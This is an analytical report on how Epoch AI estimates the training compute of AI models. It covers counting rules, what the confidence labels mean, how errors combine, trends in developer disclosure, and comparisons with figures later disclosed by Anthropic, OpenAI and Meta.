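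Epoch AI reports that the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, counted only pretraining and post-training. Epoch's totals are closer to the American definition. A model that Epoch lists just below 10^25 FLOP could therefore be above the EU's threshold by the EU's count, even if Epoch's figure is exactly right.

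Regulators have more reason than Epoch to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the European rule does. If the law ignores that compute, a company can stay under a threshold by using less compute in the final training run and more to generate the data for it. The company knows how much compute the data took, and a regulator can require it to disclose the figure. Epoch usually can't find out, so adopting the European rule would mean adding a guess to most of its recent estimates.

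Some recent proposals don't use totals for single models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They look for a definition that companies can't avoid by relabeling their work, and they would rather count too much than too little. Counting everything an AI company does is the simplest definition that meets their criteria, but they propose a narrower one, mainly so that companies can still use compute freely for safety research and for giving outsiders access to models.

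*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the bookkeeping for such a limit. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours, chip type, model and data, and then publish the share of compute that went to improving capabilities. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%. The log includes experiments, reward models and synthetic data, and nobody has to decide which model they belong to. But the method needs records that only the company has. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating and that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The nearest equivalent for outsiders is Epoch AI's estimates of the company-wide computing power that five large developers use.

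OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. This covers less of a model's training than any of the other measures. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could expand that stage without limit and the loss would stay the same, while Epoch's total would rise.

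### Operations in different number formats

The remaining dispute is about what to count as one operation. Epoch ignores number format, and the objection is that a developer who switches to a smaller format can perform more operations on the same chips without necessarily getting a better model.

This matters most for trends over many years. When developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit formats around 2020, training compute could in theory have risen almost sixfold without more chips or time, going by the peak speeds in Epoch's survey of hardware from 2021. Someone who assumes that hardware grew as fast as FLOP would overestimate the growth in hardware.

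A correction would need a conversion rate, though, and there are several candidates. A 16-bit operation would count as half of a 32-bit one based on the number of bits, but as about a sixth based on the speeds in that survey. The rate also varies between chips. An H100's peak is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, but for the H800, a version of the same chip for the Chinese market, Epoch AI used peaks that differ by a factor of only 1.5. A run of 10^25 FLOP in FP8 would convert to 5 × 10^24 BF16 operations at the H100's rate and 6.5 × 10^24 at the H800's.

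An unadjusted count can also be more useful than one weighted by chip speed. Suppose two developers train the same architecture on the same data, one in BF16 and one in FP8, and the models are about equally capable. The unadjusted count gives both the same total, while the weighted count would halve the FP8 model's total. This argument fails if the lower precision noticeably harms the model, but the right discount would then depend on the amount of harm, which can't be worked out from the chip's speed.

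Epoch lacks the data to correct all its figures for number format anyway. Malik found a number format for 339 models and a training compute figure for 1,379, so Epoch could convert at most a quarter of its figures without guessing. Dean and Larsen propose counting chip-time instead, which avoids the question of formats but requires someone to decide how to weight an hour on a GB200 against an hour on an H100. Researchers more interested in hardware use than in the number of operations can use the database's separate field for chip-hours, though only 215 models had an entry in March 2026.

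## What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to nearly every entry in its database to show how far off the figures might be. For most entries, the label is the only measure of uncertainty. In March 2026, Malik found an explicit upper bound on training compute for only 41 of 3,237 models and a lower bound for 26.

### The three intervals

Epoch AI's documentation defines each label as a 90% confidence interval, so the true value should lie inside the interval for about nine estimates in ten. Epoch writes the limits as ±3x, ±10x and ±31x, but these are factors to multiply and divide by. For a recorded figure of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, they give:

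| Label | Factor | Lower limit (FLOP) | Upper limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Likely | 10 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | about 31 | 6.5 × 10^22 | 6.2 × 10^25 |

The factors correspond to 0.5, 1, and 1.5 orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The top of the Speculative interval is nearly 1,000 times the bottom.

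Epoch AI's main data page defines the labels differently from the documentation. It describes Confident records as "accurate within a factor of 3x", with no mention of 90%. A reader would conclude that no Confident figure is off by a factor of 4, but the documentation allows for one in ten to be off by more than a factor of 3. If exactly 90% of the intervals were right, the true values for about 140 of the database's 1,429 compute figures would lie outside their intervals. The documentation's definition is safer to use.

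On its charts, Epoch marks Speculative models with a small question mark but not Likely ones, although the figures for Likely models could easily be off by a factor of 5.

### One label for three numbers

The single label reflects whichever is most uncertain out of training compute, parameters and dataset size, ignoring blank fields. Epoch AI says this is usually compute, as the 6ND rule would suggest. For example, if the parameter count is exact but the number of tokens is uncertain by a factor of 5, the compute estimate is also uncertain by a factor of 5.

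The label is only an upper limit on the uncertainty about compute. For example, a developer might publish its total compute and parameter count but not how many times it repeated the data. The dataset size would then be a guess, so the entry could be labeled Likely or even Speculative although the compute figure is exact. A researcher who drops every Speculative entry from a study of training compute may therefore discard some good figures.

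A label can also drop to a lower confidence level when Epoch adds information. A model with a published parameter count and nothing else would be labeled Confident. If Epoch then added a rough compute estimate, the label should change to Likely or Speculative, even though the parameter count was as reliable as before.

In late November 2026, 3,535 entries had a confidence status but only 1,429 had a compute figure, so at least 2,106 of the statuses can't describe compute. Some statuses may also fall outside the three main labels. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, a guide to one part of the database, lists three more options: Unknown (too little information for even a speculative estimate), Wrong (a known error waiting for correction) and Unverified (nobody has assessed the estimate yet).

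### How Epoch assigns a label

Epoch's staff choose a label by considering which parts of an estimate are uncertain and by how much. An entry is Confident if the developer reports compute, parameters and dataset size. It is also Confident if the staff can calculate the missing figure without assumptions, for example from the published chip type, number of chips, training time, number format and utilization.

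An entry normally stays Confident if utilization is the only assumed value. Epoch's usual range for utilization is 30% to 50%, and both ends are within a factor of 1.3 of the geometric mean, about 39%. But actual utilization can fall outside that range. Reflection's Beam model averaged about 13% over its whole pretraining period, so an estimate that assumed 40% would have been 3.1 times too high, just outside the Confident interval.

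Epoch AI gives MedBERT as an example of a Likely estimate because its number format and use of tensor cores are unreported, which could change the compute by a factor of 4. Whether that should rule out a Confident label depends on which figure Epoch records. At the tensor-core peak and 30% to 50% utilization, MedBERT's one V100 would have performed 2.3 to 3.8 × 10^19 operations in its week of training. At a quarter of that speed, it would have performed 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^18. An estimator who assumes the wrong speed would be off by a factor of 4, or more if the utilization is also wrong. But a recorded figure of 1.5 × 10^19, the geometric mean of the lowest and highest values, would be within a factor of 2.6 of every value in both ranges.

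Epoch AI sometimes records the geometric mean of two estimates. For DNABERT, a model of DNA sequences, the hardware method gives 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP and 6ND gives 8.1 × 10^19, so Epoch AI entered about 1.1 × 10^20. It labels the entry Confident even though the hardware calculation assumes the number format and the utilization. The label seems right, because 6ND needs neither assumption and the two results are less than a factor of 2 apart. However, the same sample record lists 16 million parameters, while the 6ND calculation uses 110 million, nearly seven times as many. If the larger number is correct, the recorded parameter count is well outside the Confident interval. The record's hardware fields also disagree with its notes, so some of the values in the guide's sample may come from another model.

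Epoch labels an estimate Speculative when it has only credible ranges for nearly all the inputs, such as hardware and training time. Its example is GPT-4, but the label is hard to reconcile with Epoch's 90% interval for that model, 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Both ends are within a factor of 2.6 of the central estimate, 2.1 × 10^25, which would normally make the estimate Confident. The Speculative label would allow anything from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, or from less compute than Llama 2 70B to more than Grok 4. Even running at full speed for 100 days, the 25,000 chips in the leaked description could have performed only 6.7 × 10^25 operations. If the leak is roughly right, the 90% interval is much more believable than the wider range, and the label is better read as a warning about the source.

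A newer description of the labels, which Our World in Data republishes, is mostly about sources:

- Confident estimates use specific technical details from reliable sources, such as a developer's paper stating that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days.
- Likely estimates use the same methods with less reliable inputs, such as a detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast or the size of a data center.
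- Speculative estimates are best guesses from methods or sources that Epoch considers informative but has little confidence in, such as a comparison with models of similar capability.

By this description, a detailed leak would make GPT-4's estimate Likely.

The labels originally had no numbers attached. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defined an entry as Confident if sources reported all the inputs and the estimate needed no significant assumptions. An entry was Likely if Epoch had to assume some inputs but most of the key information was available, and Speculative if the estimate rested on several assumptions that could be wrong. Epoch AI redefined the labels as 90% intervals on June 19, 2024, when it launched its public data hub.

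The two systems can give the same entry different labels. An entry with an assumption that could change the result by only 30% might have been labeled Likely under the old wording, but it is clearly Confident under the new definition. Epoch's changelog mentions the new definition but no review of existing labels, and the database already held over 800 notable models. Some older entries may therefore still have labels from the earlier system.

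### Combining several errors

Epoch's documentation covers how to judge one uncertain input but gives no formula for combining several. The hardware method multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too. The usual approach is therefore to work on a logarithmic scale, where the errors add.

Two assumptions make the calculation simple. One is that each error is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the estimate. The other is that the errors are independent, so an overestimate of the number of chips doesn't make an overestimate of the training time more likely. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the factors within which the estimator is 90% sure of each input, the factor u for the whole estimate is:

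log₁₀ u = √[(log₁₀ u₁)² + (log₁₀ u₂)² + …]

This is called adding in quadrature. The log-normal assumption is common for quantities that could be off by large factors. Cottier and colleagues used it for the ratio of a model's total development compute to that of its final training run, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses it for estimates of harm from AI, with 95% intervals.

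Suppose an estimator knows the number of chips within a factor of 2, the training time within a factor of 2 and the utilization within a factor of 1.3:

| Input | Factor | log₁₀ of factor | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 0.301 | 0.0906 |
| Training time | 2 | 0.301 | 0.0906 |
| Utilization | 1.3 | 0.114 | 0.0130 |
| Total | | | 0.1942 |

The square root of 0.1942 is 0.441, and 10^0.441 is about 2.76, so the estimate is just inside the Confident range. Multiplying the three factors gives 5.2, but an error that large would require all three inputs to be at their limits in the same direction. The largest uncertainties dominate the result, so knowing the utilization exactly would reduce the combined factor only from 2.76 to 2.67.

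The margin is small, though. The 61 utilization figures that Malik found in the database have a mean of 37% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, which suggests a 90% range of about 19% to 55%. Using that range increases the utilization error from a factor of 1.3 either way to 1.7, and the combined factor rises to about 3.05, just outside the range for Confident. If the number format were also unknown and could change the result by a factor of 2 either way, the combined factor would be about 3.7. A bell curve describes the format error only crudely, because a guess about the format is either right or wrong.

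Quadrature can also make weak evidence look strong. For GPT-4.5, Epoch's 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 chips and 90 to 165 days. With utilization between 30% and 50%, these give a central estimate of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and a combined uncertainty factor of only 2.1, well within the range for the Confident label. But the chip count assumes that OpenAI used the Arizona site, and the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that it used another, which could make the error much larger.

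### Labels as standard deviations

Statistical work usually needs a standard deviation instead of an interval. In a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the center, so the conversion is:

standard deviation = log₁₀ u ÷ 1.645

| Label | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Half of estimates are within a factor of | Chance of an error above a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
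| Confident | 0.29 | 1.6 | 10% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 2.6 | 43% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 4.1 | 60% |

If the log-normal assumption holds, even a Speculative figure has a 40% chance of being within a factor of 3.

If the errors in two models' estimates are independent, the standard deviation of the ratio between the estimates is √2 times that of one estimate. The ratio between two Confident figures is therefore uncertain by a factor of 4.7, and the ratio between two Likely figures by a factor of 26. A chart that ranks models by training compute will often have neighboring models in the wrong order.

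Adding recorded figures together can underestimate the total, because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail that raises its mean above its median. If the recorded figure is the median, the mean is 1.25 times that figure for a Confident estimate, 2.7 times for a Likely one and 8.8 times for a Speculative one. A sum for many Speculative models would therefore, in theory, be far too low. But multiplying it by 8.8 would overcorrect, because much of that factor comes from values so large that no developer had enough chips to reach them.

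The values in the table are best treated as upper limits on the uncertainty. "Confident" is Epoch's highest label, so it covers both estimates that could be off by a factor of 3 and totals that the developer published. The two estimates for Llama 2 70B differ by only 9%, so a standard deviation of 0.29 greatly overstates the uncertainty about that model.

### Shared errors and growth trends

If errors were independent, they would largely cancel out over many models. On a logarithmic scale, the average of 100 Confident estimates would be uncertain by a factor of only 1.12. But Epoch's estimates share assumptions. Many use the same 30% to 50% range for utilization, and many use a number format guessed from the model's year. If typical utilization is really 20%, the estimates that assume 40% are too high by a factor of two, and averaging more of them doesn't remove that error.

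For n estimates with the same standard deviation σ, and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the variance of the average is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With a correlation of 0.3, the average of 100 Confident estimates is uncertain by a factor of 1.84, and averaging a million would reduce that only to 1.83.

A shared error doesn't necessarily affect the growth rate. If every estimate is twice too high, the whole trend line moves up and its slope stays the same. The slope changes when the shared error changes over time:

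measured growth = true growth × yearly change in the error

Wrong assumptions about utilization could bias the measured growth rate of training compute. If estimators assumed a constant 40% while true utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, as it did in Epoch AI's sample of 22 models, a measured growth rate of 4.1 times a year would correspond to a true rate of about 4.5. If true utilization instead fell from 40% to 18% over four years, the true growth rate would be about 3.4. The actual effect must be smaller, because only hardware-based estimates with an assumed utilization are affected. Benchmark-based estimates can also make growth look faster than it is, since they tend to be too high for newer models.

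The usual statistical check does not detect errors that come from a shared assumption. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. It calculated such intervals by bootstrapping, or drawing many random samples of models from the database and refitting the trend to each one. The interval therefore reflects the choice of models and the scatter between them, including scatter from independent errors. But every sample uses the same recorded figures, so an assumption that biases many of those figures biases all the samples in the same way.

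Independent errors matter little for a long trend. If 300 models labeled Likely were spread evenly over 14 years, their independent errors would make the growth rate uncertain by only about 3%. With 50 such models over two years, the growth rate would be uncertain by a factor of nearly 1.8. Claims that growth has recently sped up or slowed down are therefore much less reliable than estimates of the long-run rate. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year after February 2022, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

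Epoch selects frontier models by their recorded compute, so a model is more likely to make the top ten if its estimate is too high. If estimates for the largest models have become less certain as developers disclose less, this bias has probably grown, which would make the frontier trend slightly too steep.

Epoch's review process may also have made the data look more regular than they are. The older Epoch AI guide included a step for reviewers to check whether a new model used much more or less compute than others from the same year. This is a sensible way to catch typing errors, but it makes reviewers less likely to question a wrong figure that fits the trend than a correct one that doesn't.

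Some apparent confirmations of the trend compare Epoch's estimates with each other. Epoch AI extended a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 and got 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, close to the "actual" figure of 5 × 10^25, which was also Epoch's own estimate. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, fitted a forecasting model to 296 database entries from 2017 to 2023. For 2020 to 2023, the observed numbers of AI models above various compute levels all fell within its 90% intervals. This shows that the forecasting model can reproduce Epoch's database, which is a weaker result than reproducing the true numbers.

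Their forecast intervals reflect uncertainty about the growth of computing power and how developers divide it among models, but not errors in individual entries. Similarly, the 80% intervals in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cover uncertainty about hardware prices, the length of training runs and the spread of compute across models, but not the accuracy of the figures behind that spread.

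### How many entries have each label

Epoch's documentation doesn't break down the 3,535 confidence statuses by label, for the whole database or for the 138 frontier models. The downloadable data has a column for the label, so anyone can count them. A useful count would include only entries with a compute figure, since more than half of the statuses belong to entries without one.

The largest recent models probably have lower confidence labels than the rest. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Only six of the 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list had high-precision estimates based on parameters and data. The pattern would be less clear in a count of all 138 frontier models, because many of the older ones came with detailed papers.

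### Testing the intervals

A set of 90% intervals is well calibrated if about 90% of them contain the true value. There seems to be no published test of this for Epoch's labels. The closest is Epoch's check of its benchmark method, which left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from their benchmark scores. All seven estimates were within a factor of 5 of the known figure. That would fit the Likely label, although the newer description treats comparisons with similar models as Speculative. The check covers only one method and only models open enough for their compute to be known.

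To test the labels properly, a researcher would need estimates and labels that Epoch recorded before the developer disclosed the true figure. Old copies of the database could supply these. The disclosed figure would have to cover the same stages of training as Epoch's total, or a difference in definition would look like an error. The researcher would also need to know whether the label described compute or one of the other two fields.

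The test would also need many cases. If 18 of 20 intervals contained the true value, the real rate could be between 68% and 99%, with 95% confidence. If 90 of 100 did, the range would still be 82% to 95%. Each label would need its own test, because Confident intervals could be too wide while Speculative ones were too narrow.

For Confident entries, a success rate near 100% would not be surprising, because the label includes figures that are almost exact, but a rate well below 90% would be worrying. Even a good result might not apply to the most secretive companies, because the test could use only models whose developers eventually published their compute.

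## What developers disclose, and how estimates compare

Each of Epoch AI's methods needs at least one fact that a developer published or let slip, and the coverage of the database's fields shows how scarce such facts are. In late November 2026 Epoch AI gave these counts for its 3,731 models:

| Field | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
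| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Passes through the data | 809 | 22% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Batch size | 251 | 7% |
| Model FLOP utilization (MFU) | 63 | 2% |
| Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) | 25 | 1% |

The counts are only a rough guide to disclosure. Epoch's staff estimated most of the compute figures themselves and sometimes infer the chip type from the developer and year, so the compute and chip rows overstate what developers published. The batch size row probably understates it, since many papers give a batch size but few users of the database need one.

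### What the gaps do to each method

At least 948 models have a parameter count but no compute figure. Most of them probably lack a figure for the amount of training data, because the 6ND rule estimates compute from only that and the parameter count.

The hardware method requires more inputs that developers may not disclose. At most 558 models have both a number of chips and a training time, and at least 302 have a number of chips but no time. Some developers publish chip-hours instead, which work just as well. Epoch AI mentions others who give the training time only as "months", which could mean two months or six, and those two estimates would differ by a factor of 3.

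Utilization is nearly always assumed rather than measured. Only 63 models have an MFU value, and even if all of them also had a training time, the other 495 models with a training time would need an assumed value. At least one of the 63 values, for Llama 2 70B, probably isn't a measurement. Very few entries therefore contain a measured value that could show whether the usual range of 30% to 50% is wrong for recent models.

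The benchmark method doesn't require technical details about the model being estimated, but it does require other models whose compute is known. As the leading companies publish less, more of those reference models come from other developers and earlier years, so the method tends to overestimate the compute of newer, more efficient models.

### The documented models are not a random sample

If developers withheld their figures at random, 1,429 models would be plenty for most studies. But the gaps follow a pattern. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of those above 10^25 FLOP, 19 came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch rated none of those 19 estimates as high-precision. Of the 14 models from other developers, nine had that rating. (The list uses its own ratings of high-precision, low-precision and speculative instead of the database's confidence labels.)

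Whether a model gets onto such a list also depends on publicity. Epoch reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware, then searched benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These searches would miss a model that a company uses only internally. Anthropic had three such models between August and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The newest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

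A study of models with known compute therefore over-represents open-weight models, academic models and older commercial ones. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. If the undisclosed models are the largest, the database understates how fast the frontier of training compute has grown. If they are very capable but used only moderate amounts of compute, the frontier trend may be right, but it would be wrong to assume that the most capable models lie on it. Epoch calculates its intervals by drawing new random samples from the database, which can't correct either problem because the missing models aren't in any of the samples.

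Missing figures also affect the "frontier" subset. Ranking a model among the top ten by training compute requires at least a rough figure, so a model may be absent from the subset only because its developer disclosed nothing.

### How disclosure declined

In December 2026, Bachler and two colleagues at Our World in Data looked at how much of the data on training compute comes from developers. In their chart of notable models since 1950, most of the points are Epoch's indirect estimates, and only a few are figures that developers reported.

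In a summary titled *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, co-author Ritchie (2026) adds that about half of the models aren't on the chart because they have no compute figure. Coverage is still better than the 38% for the whole database, presumably because Epoch puts more effort into notable models. Ritchie says the gaps exist because researchers can't come up with an estimate. This is probably right for the leading models, because Epoch handles major releases first, but it is a little too strong as a general explanation, since Epoch adds some figures long after it creates the entry.

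Information about training compute is much scarcer for the leading models than for the average one. In a timeline of leading models by Ritchie and her colleagues, none has a figure published by its developer, and almost all of those from the past year lack even a crude estimate.

Developers used to disclose more. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in 2020 listed the parameters, training tokens and FLOP for every version of the model, but its GPT-4 report three years later gave none of these. The mid-2025 list suggests that outsiders then came to know even less. Epoch rated as speculative three of the ten listed models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in 2023 and 2024, and seven of the nine they released in the first half of 2025.

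That change probably happened because companies began releasing more reasoning and video models, not because they became more secretive. The three companies had also disclosed very little about the earlier models, but Epoch could estimate most of those from benchmark scores. It doesn't use that method for reasoning models, and there were no standard benchmarks for video models.

Some developers still disclose training details. The 2026 reports on DeepSeek-V4, Arcee's Trinity Large and Reflection's Beam all give active parameters and at least an approximate number of training tokens. Reflection also published its utilization, which was rather low. Companies that release their weights have less to protect, since anyone can already inspect the architecture.

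### Reasons for secrecy and for publication

OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. More recently, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic also gave a competitive reason, saying the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

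It isn't obvious how much a single FLOP total would help a competitor. Rivals could compare it with the model's benchmark scores to see how efficiently the developer turns compute into capability, and so whether their own methods are behind. They could also combine it with chip prices to get a rough cost. They couldn't use it to learn how the developer designed the model or chose its data. The disadvantages to the developer are real but seem modest. The METR redactions are weak support for keeping totals secret, because METR had seen far more than a few totals.

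Bachler and colleagues argue that companies should have to publish training compute. The companies already have the numbers and, as Ritchie points out, need them for regulatory reporting, so they could release them the same day. Publishing them would show how much of AI's progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Bachler and colleagues also note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent".

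Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's post, objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways and that an operation on an old A100 isn't equivalent to one on Nvidia's newest systems. Both points are true, but the differences are mostly small compared with the current uncertainty in estimates. Including synthetic data might raise a total by about a fifth, and converting from an 8-bit to a 16-bit format might change it by a factor of 2, while a Speculative estimate can be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. If each company stated which stages it counted and in which number format, readers could allow for most of the inconsistency.

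Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The compute allocation would help outsiders see how much computing power goes into making models more capable, but company-wide figures can't be converted into the training compute of one model.

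### Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had each been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. Both also said that outsiders had tended to overestimate Claude's training compute.

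Kaplan's explanation was that better algorithms had contributed more to recent capability gains than additional compute had. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

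According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, but considered the issue too important for the company to stay silent. McCandlish also argued for a lower legal threshold and said Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors, although it couldn't see their figures.

Epoch probably published few or no estimates for these models, so the statement is not good evidence that its estimates are too high. Almost all the leading models of the past year have no estimate on Ritchie's timeline. Anthropic keeps its parameter and token counts secret, so Epoch can't use the 6ND rule. Benchmark scores are available, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* shows that this model, released in February 2026, ranked second of 155 on Epoch's capability index at the time. But Epoch doesn't convert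 the scores of reasoning models into compute.

If Epoch had a figure for one of the 2026 models, it was at most 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. Such a figure could be five times Anthropic's ceiling, or more than five times the true value. But Anthropic didn't say which outside estimates it meant, so its remark is evidence about outsiders' estimates in general rather than Epoch's in particular.

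The closest Epoch figure is for Claude Opus 4, which the statement doesn't cover because Anthropic released it in 2025. Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. If Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 mostly stayed below 10^26, the upper half of that range looks less likely. It is still possible, because the company could have used less compute for later models as its methods improved.

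Even if Opus 4 used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch's figure would be less than twice the true value, and Epoch rated the estimate as speculative, which allows for much larger errors. But Anthropic's statement does cast doubt on part of the reasoning. Epoch has argued more than once that a very capable model from a company with plenty of chips probably required a very large training run, and it had no other evidence for GPT-4.1.

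### Nesov's revised estimate

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, had published a guess that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the 8-bit format FP8 for the initial training of its Opus 4.x models. The guess was based partly on the profit margin that Anthropic probably makes when it runs the model for customers. The cost of running a model depends on its active parameters, so the price and margin together suggest how many active parameters it has. Nesov later revised the estimate in a reply to backslashN's post about the statement.

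Nesov's original numbers were 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens. The revised ones are 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion. The 6ND rule then gives:

Original: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

Revised: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The total falls by a factor of about 4, although neither input changed by more than a factor of 2. This kind of estimate calculates the number of tokens as a multiple of the number of parameters, so the parameter count enters the calculation twice. A 1.44-fold error in the parameter count therefore changes the compute estimate by a factor of 2.1, and halving the tokens per parameter doubles that change.

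Nesov's revised guess cut the estimated FLOP to a quarter of the original, but the number of H100s Anthropic needed only by half, from about 50,000 to 25,000. The chip count fell less because the revised guess also assumes the 16-bit format BF16, in which an H100 performs half as many operations per second.

The comparison is useful because Nesov made the first estimate before the disclosure and stated its assumptions. If an Opus 4.x model is among those below 10^26 FLOP, the first estimate was at least three times too high. But Anthropic didn't name the models. Nesov thinks they probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and that the larger Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, which would be consistent with Anthropic's "most". The revised estimate doesn't confirm anything, since Nesov chose its assumptions to keep it under Anthropic's ceiling.

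### Other estimates and disclosures

A fair test needs an estimate that Epoch made before the developer disclosed anything relevant. These are the closest cases, and none of them quite qualifies:

| Model | Epoch's figure (FLOP) | Epoch's rating | What the developer disclosed | Epoch's figure ÷ disclosed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, larger version | 7.0 × 10^18 | none in the worked example | 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.3 |
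| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | high-precision | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | high-precision | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | low-precision | cost of "a few $10M's", or about 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | low-precision | under 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars | 0.3 to 3.1 |

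The two exact matches are weak evidence that Epoch's estimates are accurate. Epoch copied Inflection-2's figure from the company's announcement. For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch multiplied the parameter and token counts that Meta had published, and the same formula gives Meta's own figure, so the match shows only that Epoch entered the inputs correctly.

Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute in a message to Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI. In a note that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Mollick wrote that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and that future models would be much bigger. Comments like these gave Epoch an upper limit, but Epoch used them to make its estimate, so they can't also be used to test it.

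Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better test because Epoch estimated its compute from benchmark scores, not from cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described its cost in almost the same words the company later used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Epoch's conversion from cost to compute for that model should apply here. The benchmark-based estimate is near the middle of the resulting range. However, the range spans a factor of nine, so this comparison would not reveal an error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction, which was the benchmark method's average error in Epoch's own tests.

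Amodei also said that Anthropic hadn't used a larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This disclosure is unusually helpful because Epoch's totals don't include compute used for a larger "teacher" model.

The original Transformer has the worst ratio in the table, but the developer's figure was less accurate than Epoch's. Compared with the corrected count of operations, Epoch's example was 27% too low and the published figure was 2.4 times too high.

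### What the loss curves add

OpenAI and Anthropic have also recently published the pretraining loss of their models (lower is better). Outsiders can't convert a loss into FLOP without knowing how good the training methods were, but the loss can still support or weaken some of Epoch's guesses about which models are related.

Epoch judged that training OpenAI's o1 took more than 10^25 FLOP because it thought OpenAI had built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. In OpenAI's figures, as reported by 机器之心, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, and o3 has a loss of 0.902, as one would expect if all three started from the same pretrained model or very similar ones. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss of 0.876, which fits Epoch's view that OpenAI gave it much more pretraining.

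Anthropic's curve has a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its upgraded version (known as 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279. Epoch's compute figures for 3.5 and 3.7 differ by only 6%, even though one came from benchmark scores and the other from cost. The equal losses make it more plausible that the two models used similar amounts of pretraining compute, but the losses would also be equal if both of Epoch's figures were three times too high.

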